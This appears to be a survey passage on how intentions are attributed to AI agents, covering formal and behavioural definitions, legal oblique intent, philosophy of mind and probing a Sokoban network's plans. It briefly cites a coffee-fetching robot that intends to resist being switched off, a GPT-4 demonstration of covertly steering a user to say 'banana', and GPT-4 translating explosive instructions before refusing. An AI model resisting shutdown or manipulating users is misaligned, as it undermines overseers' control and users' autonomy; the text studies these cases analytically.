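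Alshehri and colleagues wanted their explanations to resemble those people give. They analysed 864 human explanations of play in the puzzle game Sokoban and the strategy game StarCraft, and found that people tend to point to one telling action, so their program does the same. In one example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three goals, and the weight for goal 2 over goal 1 is 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85 after four successive moves. To answer "why goal 2?", the program picks the last move, which has the highest weight. To answer "why not goal 1?", it picks the first of the four, which has the lowest weight, and uses a planner to add that the agent would have moved up instead of right if it had been heading for goal 1.

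The answer to "why not?" is a good one, because it names the point at which the routes parted. The answer to "why?" is less convincing. The weights are running totals, and the four moves added 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The first move did the most to separate the two goals, but the program names the last. Whenever evidence builds up steadily, this rule will pick the most recent move. Comparing the increases would avoid the problem. (The last move was the right one to cite against goal 3, since nothing earlier had separated it from goal 2.)

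Unlike most of the methods described so far, this one has been tested in several user studies. Its explanations matched people's own in over 73% of the Sokoban scenarios tested. In two further studies, one on Sokoban and one on detecting illegal fishing, it did better than the alternatives on measures such as understanding, trust and the quality of people's decisions.

However, the method explains why an observer should believe that the agent has a goal, not why the agent acted. For example, the agent's move left is a reason to think it wants the parcel, but it doesn't explain why the agent went left. The claim that the agent would have moved up comes from a planner that assumes an efficient route. If this agent tends to take detours, it might have moved right anyway.

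### More than one goal at once

When a method divides a total probability of 1 among single goals, evidence for one goal counts against the others, even though an agent can have several goals at once. Intention values allow for several goals. An agent that delivers a parcel and then charges can score close to 1 for both, but the scores don't show how the two goals are related. Montese argues that existing methods for explaining agents by their purposes, including weight of evidence and policy graphs, assume that an agent pursues either one goal or the most probable ones in a set.

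The braking car in Montese's example was trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and at first it could do both. When another vehicle merged, the two goals conflicted and safety took priority. Montese also plans to work out from an agent's behaviour which goals are independent, which conflict and which help each other.

A simple way to represent two goals is to give each a reward and let the agent weigh them. If the parcel robot wants only to deliver, the β that makes it go left 75% of the time in the hall also makes it deliver 80% of the time in the parcel room, but the robot delivers 90% of the time. If a delivery is instead worth 1 and charging is worth 0.6, a β of 5.5 gives predictions of 75% and 90%, matching the robot's behaviour. On this account, the robot turns right because it values the charger, not because it is careless.

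This perfect fit is weak evidence because the observer adjusted two numbers to match two frequencies. The robot might also alternate between goals, setting out to deliver in three episodes out of four and to charge in the fourth. Inverse planning can allow for changing goals, as the second model in the table of experiments does, but the choices in the hall look the same whether or not the goal changes.

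The harder building would help tell these robots apart if they had time to learn that going left now usually fails. The careless robot that wants only parcels would go left 57% of the time. The robot that wants both would go left only 10% of the time, because a sure 0.6 at the charger is worth more than a one-in-five chance of a delivery. The robot whose goal alternates would still go left about 75% of the time.

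## Side effects, mistaken beliefs and outcomes the agent did not aim at

Watching an agent in new buildings can show which of two goals it has only if the goals sometimes require different actions. Pursuing an aim and pursuing its side effect may always require the same actions. Suppose every delivery scuffs the parcel room floor and nothing else scuffs it. A robot that wants to deliver parcels and a robot that wants to scuff floors will then behave identically in every building.

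### A scuffed floor, a locked door and a narrow corridor

In the hall, the parcel robot has an intention value of 0.54 and an intention quotient of 0.675 for both delivering and scuffing. A policy graph can't treat the two as separate desires, because the robot would fulfil both in the same room with the same action. Yet almost anyone would say that the robot goes left in order to deliver, and that the scuffs are a by-product. They would expect it to keep delivering if someone fitted softer wheels.

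Now suppose someone locks the parcel room after training. The robot has stopped learning, so it still goes left three times out of four and gets no further than the door. Its old belief map gives a value of 0.8 for delivering after a left turn. A policy graph built from new observations gives 0 because the robot never delivers. The quotient is 0/0 because the best and worst policies both fail.

An ordinary judge would say that the robot is trying to deliver and failing, just as someone who walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed still intends to buy bread. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reports that under UK law, since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people can intend something impossible if they thought it was possible. But a person would stop expecting the shop to be open after a few wasted trips. If the robot tries the same door for the thousandth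 time, a judge may doubt that it expects anything, even though the value in its belief map is still 0.8.

Luck causes the opposite error. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor four squares long, with the delivery point at the other end. At each step it moves forwards or backwards at random, and it stays put if it backs into the wall. It will eventually reach the delivery point, so its intention value is 1. The best policy also succeeds with probability 1, and a policy of always moving backwards never succeeds, so the quotient and the scope of agency are both 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed the quotient for agents with fixed policies, but they say their definitions extend naturally to random ones. Under their thresholds, this robot's behaviour would count as intentional.

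No ordinary judge would agree, because the robot would wander in the same way wherever the delivery point was. A deadline helps, but less as it gets longer. If the robot had to arrive within three moves, the fewest possible, it would succeed one time in eight, a quotient of 0.125. With ten moves, the quotient would already be 0.57. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which compares an agent with one that acts at random, scores this robot 0 whatever the deadline. But it can't distinguish delivering from scuffing either, since both goals predict the same actions.

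### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

The remark about softer wheels points to a better test, which is whether the agent would still act as it does if some outcome no longer depended on its action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition. Suppose an agent takes one action rather than another, and an outcome follows. The agent intended the outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the same outcome.

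For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still have a reason to start it if something else were certain to destroy the car. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

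The formal version uses a causal model of the agent's decision, the chance events around it and the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. A *setting* fixes the result of every chance event, so a setting and a policy together determine everything that happens. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there are a set of variables Y that includes the outcome, a set of settings W for each variable, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

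E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with each variable in Y held, in its settings W, at the value it would have had under π]

The setting in question must belong to W for that outcome, and shrinking Y or any W must break the inequality. The alternative policy comes from a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed.

One version of the parcel robot always goes left, always delivers and cares only about deliveries, which are worth 1 each. The alternative is to go right and deliver only if it ends up in the parcel room anyway. Left turns succeed in settings with a total probability of 0.8, so the outcome has to be guaranteed in those settings.

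| What is guaranteed if the robot goes right | Expected utility of going right | Expected utility of going left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
| The scuffs | 0 | 0.8 |
| Being in the parcel room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A delivery | 0.8 | 0.8 |

So the robot intends to deliver but not to scuff the floor. Guaranteeing both the delivery and the scuffs would also make going right as good as going left, but the scuffs contribute nothing to this, so the requirement that Y be as small as possible excludes them. The robot also intends to enter the parcel room, as a means to delivering. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

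The original robot sometimes goes right, even though going left is already the better choice without any outcome being guaranteed. No outcome therefore explains the right turn, and the robot intends nothing by it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that agents trained by reinforcement learning frequently take actions without an apparent purpose, and suggest that some of these actions are left over from exploration.

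The sets in the definition deal with two further problems. First, an agent may need several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money for only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing one benefit would not stop her from giving, but guaranteeing all three would. Second, an outcome may happen by luck. If a colleague delivers the parcel in one episode out of ten whatever the robot does, a guarantee changes nothing in those episodes, so W excludes them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes only those outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

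The definition also gives the right answer about the locked door, because of the words "in its own model". The expected utilities depend on what the agent believes, and the robot's training left it with a model in which left turns lead to deliveries. Using the agent's beliefs also gives the right answer in an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

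### Best outcomes, reference sets and the trolley

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already used nearly the same test, but to find which variables an agent intends to affect. By this test, a surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives. They also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible for that variable, so the surgeon intends survival and not death.

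This condition is too strict. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Suppose the program does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence. Under the older definition, the program intends this lucky result but not the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have doubts about applying the word "intends" to unlikely results. They find it more natural to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, and that a doctor who gives an operation a 30% chance of success hopes to cure the patient. In law, however, an unlikely result can still be intended. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits, he is held to have intended the killing, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. A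 commitment threshold of 0.5 matches everyday speech in these cases, so under it the assassin would not count as intending to kill.

The reference set also affects which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If the reference set contains only the option of taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it contains only the other job, he intends just to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Both answers seem reasonable, but an explanation of his choice needs to state which alternative it uses.

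The difference between a means and a side effect matters in ethics. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, an action with a bad effect can be permissible if the good effect outweighs the bad one and the agent intends the good effect but does not intend the bad one, either as an end or as a means. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. The person who pulls the lever does not intend that death, because they would pull it even if the one person were going to survive. In another version, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the person there. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this version.

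Whether the formal definition counts a death as intended can depend on how finely the modeller divides up events. If hitting the person and the person's death are separate variables, an agent who pulls the lever in the loop version of the trolley problem intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent also intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way.

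The scuffs raise the same difficulty if the robot delivers parcels by scraping them across the floor. If the model treats the scraping and the mark it leaves as one variable, the robot intends to scuff the floor, but if it treats them as two, the robot intends only to scrape. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The formal definition doesn't solve it, so anyone who wants to deny intending a harm can ask for the harm to have its own variable.

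### Changing the outcome and watching the agent

To apply these definitions, an investigator has to know what the agent wants and believes. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version that can be used without this knowledge. The investigator changes the environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome. As before, the sets must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that this version matches the original for an agent that finds the best policy after any change to its environment, and that keeps its old policy only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

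Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was in front of them, so by this test they intended to get it. A full test would check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues call this infeasible, so they conclude only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent.

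Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

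In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana unprompted, the model agreed that it was a good choice, but if the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. When they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the user first towards monkeys and then towards bananas.

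These demonstrations don't measure how often the model reacts this way, because the paper prints only one exchange for each condition and gives no success rates. The criterion is also ambiguous. Ward and colleagues say the model changes its policy if the meaning of its output changes. The meaning did change after the user mentioned an apple, since the model commented on the apple and gave a new hint. They count this as the same policy because the model was still aiming for a banana, but to judge that, they have to assume what the model was trying to do.

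In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, this shows that the model had intended the user to learn how to make it, but the paper questions this result and gives two other possible explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A control prompt would have helped. If the model also refused when the user said they did *not* know how to make C-4, then the name caused the refusal, not the user's claim to know already.

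The parcel robot shows another limit of this test. Its policy depends only on which room it is in, so it would go left even if someone had already delivered its parcel, and by this test it does not intend to deliver. Retraining it with deliveries guaranteed would probably change its behaviour, but the result would then reflect the training process as much as the finished robot.

The behavioural version can't detect the robot's intention to deliver when the door is locked. The test holds outcomes at the values they actually have under the agent's policy, and with the door locked there are no deliveries to hold fixed. The proof that the two versions agree doesn't apply, because it covers only agents that adapt perfectly to their environment, and such an agent would have noticed the lock. To attribute the intention to the robot, an investigator still needs to know its beliefs.

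### Where the preferences and beliefs come from

Whether the random robot in the corridor counts as intending to deliver depends on the utility function it is assumed to have. If it has no preferences, all policies are equally good for it without any outcome being guaranteed, so it intends nothing. If an investigator assumes that it values deliveries, its random policy is as good as any, because it always delivers in the end. Staying away would be just as good if a delivery were guaranteed, so the robot counts as delivering intentionally. To get the right answer from the definition, the investigator must already know that the robot has no preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish that.

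A belief map can partly separate what a Q-learning agent aims at from its side effects. Multiplying the map's entries by their rewards gives the Q-values, so an investigator can delete one entry and see whether the agent still prefers the same action. Without the entry for delivering, going left is worth no more than going right. If the map has an entry for scuffs, its reward is 0, and deleting it leaves going left at 0.8. The test therefore correctly identifies delivery as the aim. But entering the parcel room also earns no reward, so deleting that entry makes no difference, even though the agent enters the room in order to deliver. The method can't identify means as it does ends, because a belief map records which events the agent expects but not which of those events cause others.

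Most learned agents have no record of the outcomes they predicted. Ashton points out that an algorithm's forecasts should be easier to inspect than a defendant's, because nobody can directly observe what a person foresaw. He adds that many reinforcement learning algorithms never predict the results of their actions. An investigator can apply a definition based on the agent's own causal model to those agents only after inferring a model from their behaviour.

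### Foreseen but not wanted

Courts often don't need to know whether a defendant wanted a result. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) takes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will almost certainly kill everyone on board. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he intends the explosion and the payout but not the deaths. If the law counted only this kind of intent, he could escape a murder charge by truthfully saying that he only wanted the money.

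English law recognises *oblique intent*. Under *R v Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was a virtually certain result of his actions and he realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have partly adopted, has a similar category, acting "knowingly", which it ranks just below acting "purposely".

Ashton turns the idea into a formula. If an agent takes action a to bring about outcome o, it obliquely intends a side effect x when either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

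P(x | a) > C, or P(x | a, o) > C

The second condition covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain whenever the man gets his money. The parcel robot's scuffs meet this condition for any threshold below 1, because every delivery causes them. The dead end meets neither condition at any sensible threshold, because it follows only 20% of left turns and never occurs with a delivery.

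The formula is too broad because it never compares the action with an alternative. If the model includes whether the sun rises tomorrow, then under the formula the bomber obliquely intends the sunrise. Requiring the action to raise the probability of the side effect would fix this.

Equal scores for delivering and scuffing the floor are less of a defect in a measure of oblique intent, under which both can count as intended. However, the jury direction also requires the defendant to have appreciated that the result was virtually certain. An observer's count of scuffs shows that they always follow a delivery, but not that the robot foresaw them. The robot couldn't have foreseen them if its states contain nothing about the floor.

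### Harmful and helpful side effects

People's judgements about whether a side effect was intentional depend on more than what the agent wanted and foresaw. In "Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language" (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits, and the harm follows. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally.

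Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how people apply the word "intentionally". Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman replied in 2004 that people may call the harm intentional simply to blame the chairman, since "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found in 2010 that when people could choose among several descriptions, most chose to say that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment. That description is close to the legal category, and people's preference for it suggests that Knobe's yes-or-no question exaggerated the effect. Knobe had also found that far fewer people would say that the chairman had the *intention* of harming the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. Ward and colleagues define the notion of having an intention.

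Edouard Machery offered a non-moral explanation in 2008: people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a cost of getting something else. His example uses two outcomes that are not morally important. A man orders a large smoothie. If he hears that the price has gone up by a dollar and buys it anyway, 95% of people say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If he hears that it comes in a commemorative cup and doesn't care, only 45% say that he got the cup intentionally.

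These accounts lead to different predictions for the parcel robot. If moral judgement drives the effect, people should be more willing to call the scuffing intentional when it ruins an antique floor than when it happens to polish a dull one. The robot's behaviour, beliefs and rewards are the same in both cases, so no measure built from those alone could reproduce the difference. If Machery is right, the designer could produce the effect by adding a penalty of 0.1 for each scuff. A left turn would then be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the robot would still go left. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it would still not intend the scuffs, because guaranteeing them would make going right worth −0.08. But the robot would now be accepting a penalty, so people should become more willing to say that it scuffs the floor intentionally, even though the penalty gives it a reason to avoid scuffing.

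## Whether a high score shows an intention the agent really has

A robot in the parcel room has an intention value and an intention quotient of 0.9 for delivering. Two people could accept those figures and agree on everything else the robot does, but still disagree about whether it intends to deliver, because they have different views of what an intention is.

### Predictability and real patterns

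Daniel Dennett's answer is the most favourable to the measures. In "True Believers" (1981), he distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can use physics, or knowledge of what the system was built to do, or the *intentional stance*. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and working out what it would be rational for it to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

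- People predict one another this way all the time, with great success.
- They do so without knowing anything about what goes on inside the other person's head, and creatures with quite different insides could be just as predictable.
- So to have beliefs, desires and intentions is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

On this view, maximum-entropy goal-directedness comes close to measuring the right thing, because it scores how much a proposed goal improves predictions. The intention value is less close, because an observer can get the robot's 0.54 in the hall by counting deliveries, without assuming that the robot wants anything. Dennett would ask whether "it wants to deliver" also predicts something the counts don't cover, such as what the robot will do in a new building.

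The best-known objection is that the view counts too many things as having intentions. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Anyone can predict this by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. If the outcome is a comfortable room on a winter's day, no policy would do better than the thermostat's, and leaving the heating off would always fail. The thermostat's intention quotient and scope of agency are therefore both 1, so it shows evidence of intentional behaviour by Cano Córdoba and colleagues' thresholds.

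Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and desires, and held that it differs from a person only in degree. Very little ties its states to temperature in particular, because the same switch would regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a pump. A device with many sensors and many ways of heating a house would fit far fewer situations, and we could predict much more of its behavior by treating it as wanting a warm house.

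Another worry is that a useful way of predicting something may be only a convenient fiction. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, even if the description gets some details wrong.

Listing the parcel robot's 1,000 left-or-right choices in the hall takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows that it goes left three times in four can encode them in about 811 bits, so there is a real pattern. But that frequency describes the whole pattern, and adding "it wants to deliver" doesn't shorten the encoding further. Now suppose another robot takes the shortest route to the parcel room in 1,000 buildings, each with ten two-way junctions along the way. Listing its turns could take 10,000 bits. Someone with the floor plans could replace the list with a goal and a short route-finding program, which would also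 predict the robot's turns in the next building. By Dennett's test, the second robot's goal is a real pattern, while the first robot has so far shown only a habit of going left more often than right.

Dennett also allowed that two descriptions might compress the same behaviour about equally well but disagree about particular cases, with no further fact making one of them right. The parcel robot's choice in the hall supports three goals equally well, so he could accept that nothing about that choice makes one of them correct. Critics find this hard to believe about people, who usually think there is a fact about what they were trying to do.

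### A table in place of a mind

Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He imagined a machine that can hold any conversation up to a fixed length because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It answers as sensibly as an intelligent person, but Block held that it isn't intelligent because it only looks up its answers.

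Dennett's side can object that the table would be too large for any computer to store. If a robot observes 20 yes-or-no facts at each step, a table of its responses to every possible history of ten steps needs 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. Any real machine that copes with so many situations must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Block replied that his machine only has to be conceivable, because his claim is about what intelligence is.

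The objection is less far-fetched than it sounds for the agents in this field. The parcel robot's policy is a lookup table with two rows. If someone copied its probabilities onto a card, threw away its Q-values and had a machine follow the card, the intention value, the quotient and the goal-directedness score would all stay the same. Only the belief map would distinguish the robot from the card, which has none. The argument from size works for agents that succeed in a huge range of situations, but a high score from a handful of states can't rule out a small table.

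### The state that causes the action

Someone may have two good reasons to visit an elderly aunt, affection and an inheritance, but act on only one. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason they acted on is the one that caused the visit. Realists about intention generalise this and hold that to intend something is to be in an inner state that represents it and causes the action in the right way.

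For a realist, a score calculated from behaviour is at best evidence of an intention, and even good evidence needs checking against the agent's internal workings. Belief maps belong to the agent but also fail a realist's test, because deleting a Q-learning agent's map after training wouldn't change its actions. The agent's Q-values do cause its actions, but they represent only an amount of reward.

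The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on a general account of which causal routes make an action intentional, so even a complete trace of an agent's computation might not settle whether it acted intentionally.

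### Commitment over time

Bratman also treats intentions as real states, but he cares most about their role in plans, where they resist reconsideration, prompt further planning and rule out conflicting options. A probability at one moment does not measure any of these functions.

In "Two Faces of Intention" (1984), Bratman argues that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. He imagines a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he tries for both to improve his chances of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target. Bratman holds that he hit it intentionally but had not *intended* to hit it. If he had, then by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the second, and he would have been planning something he knew to be impossible.

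The measures don't require intentions to be consistent in this way. Suppose a robot presses a button that releases either a red parcel or a blue one, with equal probability, and no parcel comes out unless the button is pressed. For each colour, the robot's intention value before pressing is 0.5, its quotient is 1 and its scope is 0.5. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, the policy-graph method would attribute both intentions to the robot, and the state also meets Cano Córdoba and colleagues' thresholds for both. Bratman would say that the robot could intend to get a parcel, but not both to get a red one and to get a blue one. Raising the commitment threshold above 0.5 avoids the conflict, but only because two outcomes that exclude each other can't both have a probability above 0.5, however the agent plans.

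Commitment could be tested more directly. Take two copies of a robot in the same corridor, one that has already set out for the parcel room and one that someone has just placed there. Offer both a slightly better alternative and compare how often they carry on:

Commitment = P(carries on | had already set out) − P(carries on | just placed there)

The parcel robot would score 0, because its policy depends only on where it is. A positive score would show that the earlier decision still affected what the robot did. The experiment should also include a case in which the parcel room is visibly locked, because a robot that keeps heading there anyway is showing stubbornness rather than what Bratman meant by intention.

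*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophical texts about intent. Its scale for purpose puts purely reactive behaviour at level 0. A system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, one at level 2 keeps a goal over a short stretch, and one at level 3 keeps it despite distractions. A separate scale grades whether the system maintains goals over time. Grading persistence comes closer to measuring commitment than a single probability does, but a language model may stay on course only because its instructions are still in the prompt, in which case its persistence is partly due to the prompt.

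Bratman's account also has a limitation. He argued that plans are valuable because people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their future selves. An agent that can recompute its best action at every step may not need to settle anything in advance, so it could pursue its goal very effectively without having intentions in Bratman's sense.

### Meaning, usefulness and consciousness

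John Searle would not accept any amount of behaviour, or any program, as sufficient. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and get back sensible answers, yet he understands no Chinese. He later set out the argument in three premises:

- Programs are purely formal: they handle symbols by their shape.
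- Minds have contents: a thought is about something.
- Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. One popular reply is that the man, like a single brain cell, doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still understand nothing. Another reply is that a robot's symbols would get their meaning from its cameras and wheels. Searle answered that the man in the room would only receive more symbols. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which many critics think relies on imagining a system too small and slow to be convincing.

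In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle called the mental states that people ascribe to machines "as-if". Saying that a lawn is thirsty is a useful way to talk about watering, but the lawn does not want anything. Searle would put a robot's intention value in the same category, whether it was 0.1 or 0.99.

Instrumentalists reply that an attribution of intention only needs to be useful. An engineer who says that the robot is trying to make a delivery has a compact explanation that helps people work alongside it. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* defends attributions on these grounds, and adds that listeners with different cultures and values may see different intentions in the same behaviour. Dennett goes further and holds that a successful attribution picks out a real pattern and is true.

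But an attribution of intention can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. The robot described earlier hates delivering but always fails to avoid it. Saying that it "wants to deliver" would help a colleague who only needs to keep out of its way, but would badly mislead an engineer repairing its planner. An instrumentalist therefore has to specify the purpose of an explanation and test whether it serves that purpose.

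The preprint also gives a reason for denying that the attributions are literally true, which is that AI systems lack consciousness and so have no intentions. It does not argue that AI systems lack consciousness or that intentions require it, and both claims are open to dispute. A woman who plans to fly to Rome tomorrow still intends to go while she is in dreamless sleep, so an intention need not be conscious all the time. Searle's view is consistent with this example, because he required only that a mental state be the kind of thing that could become conscious. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, so they would not require even the potential for consciousness.

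"Consciousness" is also ambiguous. In 1995, Block distinguished experience, or what it is like to be in a state, from access, which means information is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. If intention needs only access, researchers can look for it by finding the information and checking what it controls. If it needs experience, none of these measures helps, because their formulas would give the same score whether or not the agent had experiences.

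### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Realists want to see an inner state that represents where the agent is heading and causes it to go there. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in a neural network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had trained on 250 million moves and had no built-in model of the game. It has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

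Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked which direction the player would next step onto it from and which direction a box would next leave it in, if either ever happened. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers, to read the answers from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it plays. Each of the smaller probes used only the 32 activations at one position in one layer and had 160 adjustable parameters. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on another 1,000.

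Decoding an agent's future moves is limited evidence of intention, because someone who knows Sokoban can guess many of them from the board, and a powerful enough probe might compute them from the same information. Bush and colleagues therefore kept their probes small and compared them with probes that were given the board instead of the activations. The probes on the activations did far better. The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths grew from both ends as the network computed. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

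A probe may decode a plan perfectly even if the plan has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the parcel robot had a light that came on whenever it chose to go left. A probe could read the robot's next move from the light, but the robot would make the same move with the bulb removed. To rule this out, a researcher has to alter the supposed plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

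Bush and colleagues did this in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 where it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs, rotated and reflected. Without edits, the player took the short route. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained, random probes.

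| Layer edited | Player's path: probe's pattern | Player's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well on the player's path, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in roughly 70% of levels or more. The player has only two paths, so almost any disturbance that puts it off the short one may send it down the other. The box's route in layer 3 is the most convincing result, because the random patterns hardly ever worked there and the probes' patterns worked four times out of five.

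This is good evidence that the network represents its future moves and acts on them. It also answers Block's worry for this agent, since the network extends and revises its plans instead of looking up a stored move. Searle would not be persuaded, because the experiment shows that some internal symbols affect others, which he never doubted.

The experiment leaves two gaps in the case for calling the plan an intention. First, the researchers decoded and changed only the player's route, which is a means to its goal. They did not locate or alter the goal itself, and success still meant getting every box onto a target. Second, they reapplied the "never" patterns at every step, so the main results don't show whether a changed plan would have persisted without help, as one of Bratman's commitments should.

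### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is a definite inner goal to find. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Part of their case that goals depend on the observer is that the same goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or just to stop another mouse from getting it. Swapping the cheese for an olive would settle one of these questions, but another would always remain. The same is true of people, yet "she wants lunch" can be correct even when she hasn't decided what to eat. The difficulty shows that a goal can be vague, but not that it depends on the observer.

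A stronger objection applies to agents that respond to one another. If two mice race for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. A model of one agent in a randomly behaving environment leaves this out, and game-theoretic models that include it quickly become too large to solve. The Overcooked policy graphs have the same problem because they treat the second cook as part of the environment. If that cook starts to adapt to the first, the frequencies recorded in the graphs no longer apply.

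Identifying an agent's intention by looking inside it is difficult because of *multiple realizability*, which means that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned, but it did no better than chance.

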